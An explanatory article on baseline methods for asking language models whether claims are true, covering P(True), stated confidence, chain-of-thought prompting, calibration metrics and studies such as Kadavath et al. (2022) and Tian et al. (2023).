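# Asking Language Models Whether Claims Are True: Direct Questions, Stated Confidence and Chain-of-Thought as Baselines

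## What it means to ask a model whether a claim is true

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models that have been trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. People use them to check facts, and researchers use them to grade the output of other models, so it matters how well they can tell true statements from false ones. The simplest way to test this is to ask a model whether a given statement is true.

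Researchers ask a model whether a claim is true in three main ways. They can ask a direct question, which the model answers "true" or "false" without reasoning first. They can ask for verbalised confidence, a number the model writes for how likely the claim is to be true. Or they can use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. All three serve as baselines, simple methods that a more elaborate method has to beat.

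The example here is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate a method based on arguments for and against a claim. The prompts below are simplified and the replies are invented.

| Method | Prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Is this statement true or false? "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." Answer with one word. | False |
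| Verbalised confidence | From 0 to 100, how likely is this statement to be true? "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." Reply with a number. | 35 |
| Chain-of-thought | Is this statement true or false? "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." Think step by step, then give a verdict. | A few sentences on Kepler and Spanish censorship, ending in "False" |

Turning a numerical score into a verdict requires a cut-off, called the threshold. Freedman and colleagues set it at 50 and count a claim as true if the score is above that, so a reply of 35 means "false".

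### From next-token probabilities to a verdict

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A model answers a question in the same way, because training has made answers probable continuations of questions.

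This gives a way to read a verdict without waiting for the model to write anything. Jurafsky and Martin show it with a sentence about liking Jackie Chan: they end the prompt just before the sentiment label and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The same comparison works for "True" and "False". Suppose that after the Kepler prompt a model gives 0.30 to "True", 0.50 to "False" and the remaining 0.20 to everything else. The verdict is "false". To get a score, researchers often ignore the other tokens and rescale, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do:

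$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.50}=0.375$$

The one-word reply does not show this probability. Under greedy decoding, the model would print "False" every time, just as it would if "True" had a probability of 0.01.

"True", "true" and "True" with a space in front can all be different tokens, so someone has to decide whether to add up their probabilities. The reply may also open with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable answer letter at the first token with the answer that chat models then wrote. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two differed 51.4% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and its accuracy was 41.0% by the written answer but 34.9% by the first token. For the largest Llama 2 model, the two differed on 13.2%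 of questions. These models are old, but the check is still worth making. Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem for their open models by allowing only "true" or "false" as output.

Researchers often have to ask a model for its confidence because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives this as the reason they began asking for confidence in words or numbers. When the model gives a number, a program has to find it in the reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the number after the label "Probability:", fell back on the first standalone number between 0 and 1, and dropped the reply if there was none. In the worst case, one model on one dataset, they could use only 89.8% of replies, because long answers often hit the length limit before the model reached the probability. *What Single-Prompt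 Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats unreadable confidence as a failure separate from badly calibrated confidence. Dropping unreadable replies can also distort a comparison between methods, because if they are mostly responses to hard claims, the method that produced them looks better than it is.

With chain-of-thought, the token probability of "True" or "False" describes how likely that verdict is to follow the reasoning the model has just written. Once a model has written three sentences concluding that no Spanish ban on Kepler existed, "False" is the obvious next word, even if the two verdicts were about equally likely before the reasoning began.

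### Whose claim, and on what evidence

Studies of "whether models know what is true" often mix three different tasks.

The Kepler prompts above ask the model to judge a claim supplied by someone else, using only what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines this task strictly. The claim may come from any person or model, but the score may depend only on its text, and the model may not look anything up.

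Researchers also often ask a model to judge its own earlier answer. A researcher might ask "Which astronomer's works did Spain once ban?", get the reply "Kepler", and then ask how likely that reply is to be correct. Such answers differ as a population from claims the researcher supplies, because the model has already assigned them a high probability, whereas a supplied list can include any number of falsehoods.

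Models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, even if the content is identical. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions and placed one of the options as the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by about 16 percentage points on average when measured from the probability of "true", 18 points when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The test covered every option, right or wrong, so the gap cannot come from the models having picked better answers.

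Kim and Kang found a related bias even when the model wasn't told who had written each answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. They suggest that this may reflect agreement with the model's own belief rather than a preference for its own writing. Correct answers that they supplied got only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones, which is more worrying for fact-checking. Their main experiments used small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on short factual questions, so these differences may be larger or smaller in the best current systems. But good results on a model's own answers are weak evidence about how it will judge other people's claims.

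In the remaining task, the model also receives evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) has the model verify a claim "using general knowledge" in one prompt and "strictly against the provided evidence" in another. The right answers to the two prompts can differ. If the attached passage covers only censorship in Rome, the right response to the Kepler claim is that the evidence does not settle it, whatever happened in Spain. A test with evidence therefore measures reading as well as knowledge. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that adding retrieved documents lowered the accuracy of language models on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. Across the models and datasets tested in that paper, replacing retrieved evidence with passages chosen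 by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

In a set of $N$ claims, claim $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Four claims are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Claim | Score | Label | Squared error | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
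| A | 0.9 | true | 0.01 | true | true |
| B | 0.8 | true | 0.04 | true | true |
| C | 0.6 | false | 0.36 | true (wrong) | false |
| D | 0.2 | false | 0.04 | false | false |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. With threshold $t$,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[s_i>t]=y_i\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.7. Nothing about the model has changed between the two, and picking 0.7 after looking at the labels would be cheating.

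The Brier score needs no threshold. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2=\frac{0.01+0.04+0.36+0.04}{4}=0.1125$$

Claim C accounts for four fifths of the total. The Brier score punishes confident mistakes hardest.

Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies: of all the claims that get a score near 0.8, about 80% should be true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the claims into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of true claims $\bar{y}_m$ and the mean score $\bar{s}_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

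$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_m-\bar{s}_m\big|$$

With two bins of equal width, split at 0.5, the lower bin contains only claim D, with a gap of 0.2. The upper bin contains A, B and C. Their mean score is 0.767 and two thirds of them are true, so the gap is 0.1. The ECE is therefore ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.125. With ten bins, the default in Kim and Kang's experiments, each claim is in its own bin and the ECE of the same scores is 0.275. Using only four claims exaggerates the effect, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on the binning in real studies too, and that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

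AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the true claim and $s^{-}$ is the score of the false one. Both true claims score higher than both false ones, so the AUROC is 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

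These measures can disagree badly. If a model gave all four claims a score of 0.5, its ECE would be a perfect 0 because half of them are true, but the scores would be useless for telling true claims from false ones. Matta and colleagues make this point about calibration in general. The AUROC of 0.5 and the Brier score of 0.25 would both reveal the problem. If the original scores were instead halved to 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, their order would not change, so the AUROC would still be 1. But at a threshold of 0.5 every claim would count as false, and accuracy would drop to 0.5.

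Two papers can both report "ECE" but measure different things, because a model may rate its own answer or score a supplied claim. The label is whether the answer was right in the first case and whether the claim is true in the second. A claim score of 0.2 amounts to 80% confidence in the verdict "false". If we convert the four scores to confidence in the verdicts, using a threshold of 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, with only the verdict on C wrong. The two-bin ECE then falls from 0.125 to 0.025.

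### TruthfulQA

All of these measures need claims with known labels, and many experiments take theirs from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One example is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions to test for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because they are common in the human text it was trained to predict.

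Lin, Hilton and Evans designed the TruthfulQA questions to be hard for language models. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. The best model in their study gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Those figures are now out of date, and because the questions have been public since 2021, newer models may have been trained on them.

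Lin and colleagues scored free answers to the set's questions and counted "I don't know" as truthful. Later true-or-false tests don't allow that answer, and they need statements instead of questions, so Freedman and colleagues had language models turn the questions and reference answers into claims and then checked the results by hand. The labels are also imperfect. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of the reference answers in a sample of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes were the checker's. If even half of the disputed answers are wrong, a gap of one or two points between two very accurate methods means little.

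### What a baseline is for

Suppose a debate between two copies of a model reaches 80% accuracy on some set of claims. That number is almost uninformative on its own, because if the same model gets 80% from a one-line question, the debate has added computation but no accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues complain that fact-checking systems with many steps are rarely compared with simpler methods, so nobody can tell whether a reported gain reflects better understanding or engineering for one dataset. When they made this comparison on ClimateCheck, a simple word-statistics classifier that saw only the claim, and no evidence, beat the two top systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition.

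That result depends on the dataset as well as the systems, because a classifier with no knowledge of the climate may be able to predict the labels from the wording of the claims. Claim-only tests can reveal this, so they are useful even where evidence is available. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) uses one as the reference point for all its other conditions.

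The natural baseline for a structured method, such as a debate or a scored argument tree, is to ask the same model directly whether the same claims are true. In Freedman and colleagues' Kepler example, the model answers "false" both when asked directly and when using chain-of-thought, but their argument tree scores the claim at 0.75, which counts as "true". One such reversal could as easily be a new error as a correction. Only a count over hundreds of labelled claims can show whether errors or corrections are more common.

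## Anthropic's 2022 test of the true-or-false question

Experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, popularized using the probability of a verdict as a confidence score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question and then asked the same model whether its answer was true or false. They took the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence and called this P(True). P(True) "remains a popular baseline", according to *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text.

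Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained further as chatbots. The results are dated because the models were far weaker than current ones and because people now mostly use models with chat training, which changes how their confidence behaves.

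### Why the format mattered

Before asking models about their own answers, Kadavath and colleagues checked whether the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were correct. They used MMLU, TruthfulQA, the large task collection BIG Bench, and two other sets that test reading and logic. When the prompt labeled the options (A), (B) and (C) and the model replied with a letter, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Larger models also did no worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA when they could see the options.

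Calibration was poorer in BIG Bench's default format, which requires the model to write out the whole answer. The probability of a written answer depends on its wording as well as its content. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct replies to the same question, so they split the probability, and neither reply's share shows how sure the model is that the answer is Washington. A letter avoids this problem because it is a single token that stands for one option. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

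Multiple-choice probabilities only compare options with each other, so a model can do well by picking the least implausible one. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether the models could judge each option separately. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples did not fix this.

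They then dropped the list and asked about one answer at a time. Filled in with the Kepler example, their prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which astronomer's works did Spain once ban?
Proposed Answer: Kepler
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The next token should be "(A)" or "(B)", and the probability of "(A)" is P(True). Anthropic first tested this prompt on the correct option and one random wrong option from each BIG Bench question, so half of the proposed answers were right. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This experiment is the closest of the 2022 experiments to judging claims supplied by someone else, but it is a fairly easy test because a random wrong option can be much easier to rule out than a popular misconception.

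### Models judging their own answers

In the main experiment, the models produced the answers themselves. They answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), filled in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), did arithmetic, solved mathematical word problems (GSM8k) and wrote short Python functions (HumanEval). Kadavath and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so the model picked each token at random in proportion to its probability.

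With a fixed prompt containing six general examples, P(True) was often close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, and nearly every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, right or wrong. The largest model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably. When the prompt instead contained 20 worked examples from the same task, calibration became reasonable, but the ranking of answers improved much less. Those 20 examples came from the test set and included the correct verdicts, so the well-calibrated version of P(True) needs labelled data, unlike a plain question. A paper that uses P(True) as a baseline should report which version it ran.

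A likely reason is that a model has already scored its own wrong answers as plausible. In one experiment that supports this, models of every size sorted right answers from wrong ones more accurately when the answers came from a smaller model.

Self-assessment was still useful, because answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them. The Brier scores are easy to misread because the small models got almost everything wrong on the hard tasks. If only 3% of answers are right, giving every answer a score of 0 produces an excellent Brier score of 0.03 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

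Showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them improved the method most. In an example from the paper, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each), then asks whether Monroe is correct. The list gives the model alternatives to compare and shows which answer came up most often, in this case the right one.

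Showing the model several of its own sampled answers helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and missing words. It helped less on word problems and code, probably because two long solutions rarely match closely enough for repetition to be informative. Combined with 20 worked examples, it gave the best Brier score on every task. It also requires generating five answers instead of one. A debate that calls a model a dozen times should arguably have to beat this version of P(True) as well as the single-answer version. A supplied claim comes with no samples, but a researcher could turn it into a question and have the model answer it several times.

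### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

Measuring P(True) requires a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

They added a small output layer to the model that produces one number at the end of the question. To create training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training penalty for a prediction $p$ on that question is

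$$-\big(20\ln p+10\ln(1-p)\big)$$

which is smallest at $p=20/30$, the share of answers that were right. The method therefore needs labelled questions and access to the model's weights, which puts it closer to a probe of internal states than to plain asking.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then applied it to other tasks, with these results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

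| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Trained on trivia only: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

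The training tasks were the first four in the table, so the word problems were new to both versions. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to almost all the missing-word passages. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Its ranking carried over well to arithmetic, but the level of its scores did not. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score on that task from 0.194 to 0.042.

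Kadavath and colleagues did not establish why P(IK) transferred so unevenly. It may rely on learned cues to the difficulty of trivia questions, which reveal little about how hard it is to guess a missing word. They also tested whether P(IK) measures general difficulty instead of a particular model's knowledge. They trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, then compared the scores on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. On questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. These gaps of about 0.06 are far smaller than they would be if P(IK) closely tracked each model's own knowledge.

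P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt contained relevant evidence, although its training had included no prompts with such evidence. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18% when the question appeared alone and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded it.

### Getting one score from two probabilities

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, rescaling them as in the earlier Kepler example gives a normalised score of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the claim counts as true by the normalised score but false by the raw probability of 0.60. Normalising makes 0.5 a natural threshold, because the score is above 0.5 exactly when "True" is more probable than "False". But the score depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.75, even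 though the model was 92% likely to write something else. The amount of probability that fell outside the two words is therefore worth reporting too.

Variants of the same word can distort the ratio. If the 0.60 consists of 0.40 for "True" and 0.20 for "True" with a space in front, a program that reads only the first gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, avoided this by adding up the probabilities of each word's common variants before comparing the words.

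Some replies open with something other than "True" or "False", such as formatting. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* describes handling these by accepting synonyms such as "yes", "correct" and "accurate", or by looking further along the reply for "True" or "False" among the 20 most probable tokens. Matta and colleagues instead left out any reply where neither word was among the top predictions, which is simpler, but the remaining replies may no longer represent the full set.

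A service may also hide the probabilities. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, could not get them from the standard interface to Google's Gemini models and had to use Vertex AI, another Google service. If no other service provides them, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the model replies "True". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes this method in its comparison. The resulting estimate is rough. If the underlying probability is 0.60, the standard error is about 0.15 with 10 replies and 0.05 with 100. Asking the model to write its confidence as a number takes only one reply, and for some chat models these numbers have been better calibrated than token probabilities.

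### Self-assessment against answer likelihood

Tests from 2026 show that a model's judgement of its own answer can still help to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear whether this justifies asking the extra question, because the probability with which the model produced the answer is already available without it.

Phalod compared the two on five small open models, using ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to get low totals. One baseline used the total anyway, and another used the average per token. In each case Phalod compared the options and took the winning option's share as the confidence. The model's answer was the option with the best average, and a second prompt then asked whether that answer was true or false.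 The AUROC shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | ARC: average likelihood | ARC: total likelihood | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average likelihood | TruthfulQA: total likelihood | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
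| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, P(True) was clearly the best signal for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. The other two models picked the right answer only 28% of the time, little better than guessing among four options, so they may have had little knowledge to draw on. On TruthfulQA, total likelihood beat P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's 0.363 means its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. The comparison with total likelihood is not perfectly matched, because Phalod evaluated total likelihood on the answers selected by that score, which were not always the ones used to evaluate P(True).

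A model can use such a score to answer only the questions where its confidence is high. If Qwen 7B answered the half of the science questions with the highest P(True), 12% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 15% using total likelihood and 36% using average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the error rates were 35% with P(True), 26% with total likelihood and 39% with average likelihood. Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but miss that a fluent answer is false. Self-assessment would then be weakest on widespread misconceptions, which fact-checkers care about most. Two datasets that differ in many ways are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

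P(True) could rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On the science questions, Qwen 7B had an AUROC of 0.886 with P(True), but its ECE was 0.239, worse than the ECE of either likelihood score. The wording of the true-or-false prompt also affected ranking, as changing only the opening sentence raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

P(True) did even worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Matta and colleagues found an AUROC below 0.6 when they tested it on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other, a measure that involves no self-assessment, reached an AUROC of 0.825. Samples had also helped in the 2022 test, where showing a model its own samples improved P(True).

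### Where chat models inflate their confidence

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. Its multiple-choice probabilities were far too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected the model's calibration on three tests. With two options, this adjustment turns 0.95 into about 0.76 and leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

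Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They tested their six open chat models and the pretrained version of each on MMLU, and chat training made P(True) less well calibrated in all six cases. The expected calibration error averaged 0.10 for the pretrained versions and 0.29 for the chat versions in their normal format.

Part of the error comes from the bias described earlier towards answers presented as the model's own. The pretrained models of 2022 had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's, but a chat format marks who wrote what. The bias also appears outside multiple-choice questions. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised P(True) by an average of 19.5 points on GSM8k, 9.4 on TruthfulQA and 7.5 on MMLU questions without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these tests, the increase on MMLU was 7.6 points.

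Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the answers as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. When they presented the answers as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%. Flattery cannot explain the higher totals for the model's own answers, since it would raise confidence in the user's answers instead.

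Anthropic's researchers recommend putting the answer in the user's turn, which lowered the ECE of P(True) on MMLU by about 0.10 on average. Someone who gives a chatbot a claim and asks whether it is true already does this. The bias is a bigger risk for structured methods in which a model scores arguments it has just written.

### Using true-or-false certainty to check supplied claims

Wang, Khalid and colleagues used the two probabilities to check claims from other sources. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and Mistral 7B on 187 scientific claims, 190 claims that each combine several facts from Wikipedia, and a set of statements written by language models. Their certainty score measures how firmly the model leans towards its verdict. It is the absolute difference between the probabilities of "True" and "False", so 0.60 and 0.20 give 0.40.

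The formula sets certainty at 1 if the two most probable tokens mean the same verdict, which is questionable. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.36, "true" has 0.33 and "False" has 0.31. The total probabilities of the two verdicts differ by only 0.38, but the formula gives complete certainty because the top two tokens are spellings of the same word.

Certainty was only slightly better calibrated than a confidence score that the model wrote out. It had the lower ECE in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its average ECE was 0.321, compared with 0.339 for written confidence. That advantage comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that model, written confidence has a slightly lower average, 0.340 compared with 0.347 for certainty. The prompts also differed. The one for written confidence had the model write out its reasoning first, while the one for certainty allowed only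 a label as output.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second signal, which they call consistency. The model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another program estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other. Less contradiction means a higher score. Combining certainty and consistency gave a lower ECE than written confidence in all 15 cases. By Wang and colleagues' own figures, the combination was the best-calibrated method in only 5 cases, although they describe it as the best in nearly all settings. Consistency alone was best in 9, so adding the true-or-false probabilities often made calibration worse.

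They then built a fact-checker that answers directly when both signals are high and searches the web otherwise. With GPT-4o, it did better than FIRE, a system that uses written confidence to decide when to search. On claims that combine several facts, its F1 score for detecting false claims, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for FIRE. All four rival systems were multi-step fact-checkers, so the comparison does not show how well GPT-4o would have done with a plain true-or-false question.

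## The 2023 test of confidence stated as a number

Two papers tested the confidence that chat models state in writing, and their results seem to conflict. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was far too high.

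### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

A year earlier, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had trained GPT-3 to write its confidence level after each answer. A model can't learn this just by imitating people, because the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse than them at multiplying three small numbers.

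The training data consisted of about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's own answers. The label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. If GPT-3 solved 20% of the subtraction problems of one type, it learned to write "20%" after every answer to that type of problem, including the correct ones.

Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. Its median accuracy was 65% on these and 21% on the training problems, so to be well calibrated it had to state higher confidence than it usually had in training. Its written confidence numbers had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). Always giving the single number that had worked best in training scored 0.341, and a version of P(True) trained on the same problems scored 0.337. On multiplication and division, the written numbers scored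 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than the trained P(True) (0.117).

### How Tian and colleagues asked

Tian and colleagues tested five models without training them further: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the whole of TruthfulQA. The models gave short answers, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 decided whether each one meant the same as the reference answer.

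They varied how the model stated its confidence. The replies here are invented, for the question "Which astronomer's works did Spain once ban?"

| Prompt variant | What the model writes | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | An answer and its probability together | Kepler, 0.7 |
| Several guesses | Two or four ranked answers, each with a probability | Kepler, 0.5; Galileo, 0.3 |
| Two stages | An answer, then a probability when asked in a second message | Kepler; then 0.8 |
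| Verbal label | An answer and a phrase from a fixed list | Kepler, "Likely" |

When a model gave several guesses, Tian and colleagues scored only the one with the highest probability. They converted verbal confidence labels into numbers in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 social media users said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second measured how often the model was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of labelled questions, so it relied on known answers as well as the model's stated confidence.

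Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so for the comparison Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. This sampled probability is rough, moving in steps of 0.1, but doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

### Where the calibration error halved

The table gives the expected calibration error of the sampled probability and of two kinds of written confidence.

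| Dataset | Model | Sampled probability | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| SciQ | GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| SciQ | GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
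| SciQ | Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| SciQ | Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| SciQ | Llama 2 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude 1 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude 2 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

With one guess, written confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases, but it halved the error in only three, all on TriviaQA. With four guesses, it had the lower error in 14 and halved it in eight. The paper's best-known result, that written confidence often halves the error, therefore depends heavily on asking for several guesses. A paper that cites Tian and colleagues but asks for only one answer and one number uses a weaker baseline.

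Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But the method may work simply because a model that has to divide probability among four answers gives less to its top one. That would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

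Their other scores partly support this. They also calculated Brier scores after temperature scaling, which uses labelled questions (a fifth of the data here) to correct confidence scores that are too high or too low overall. After this correction, four guesses had a better Brier score than one guess in only 9 of the 15 cases. The sampled probability then did better than the single written number for four of the five models on TriviaQA, but the written number still did better for all five on TruthfulQA. These Brier scores also reflect accuracy, because different prompts can lead a model to different answers.

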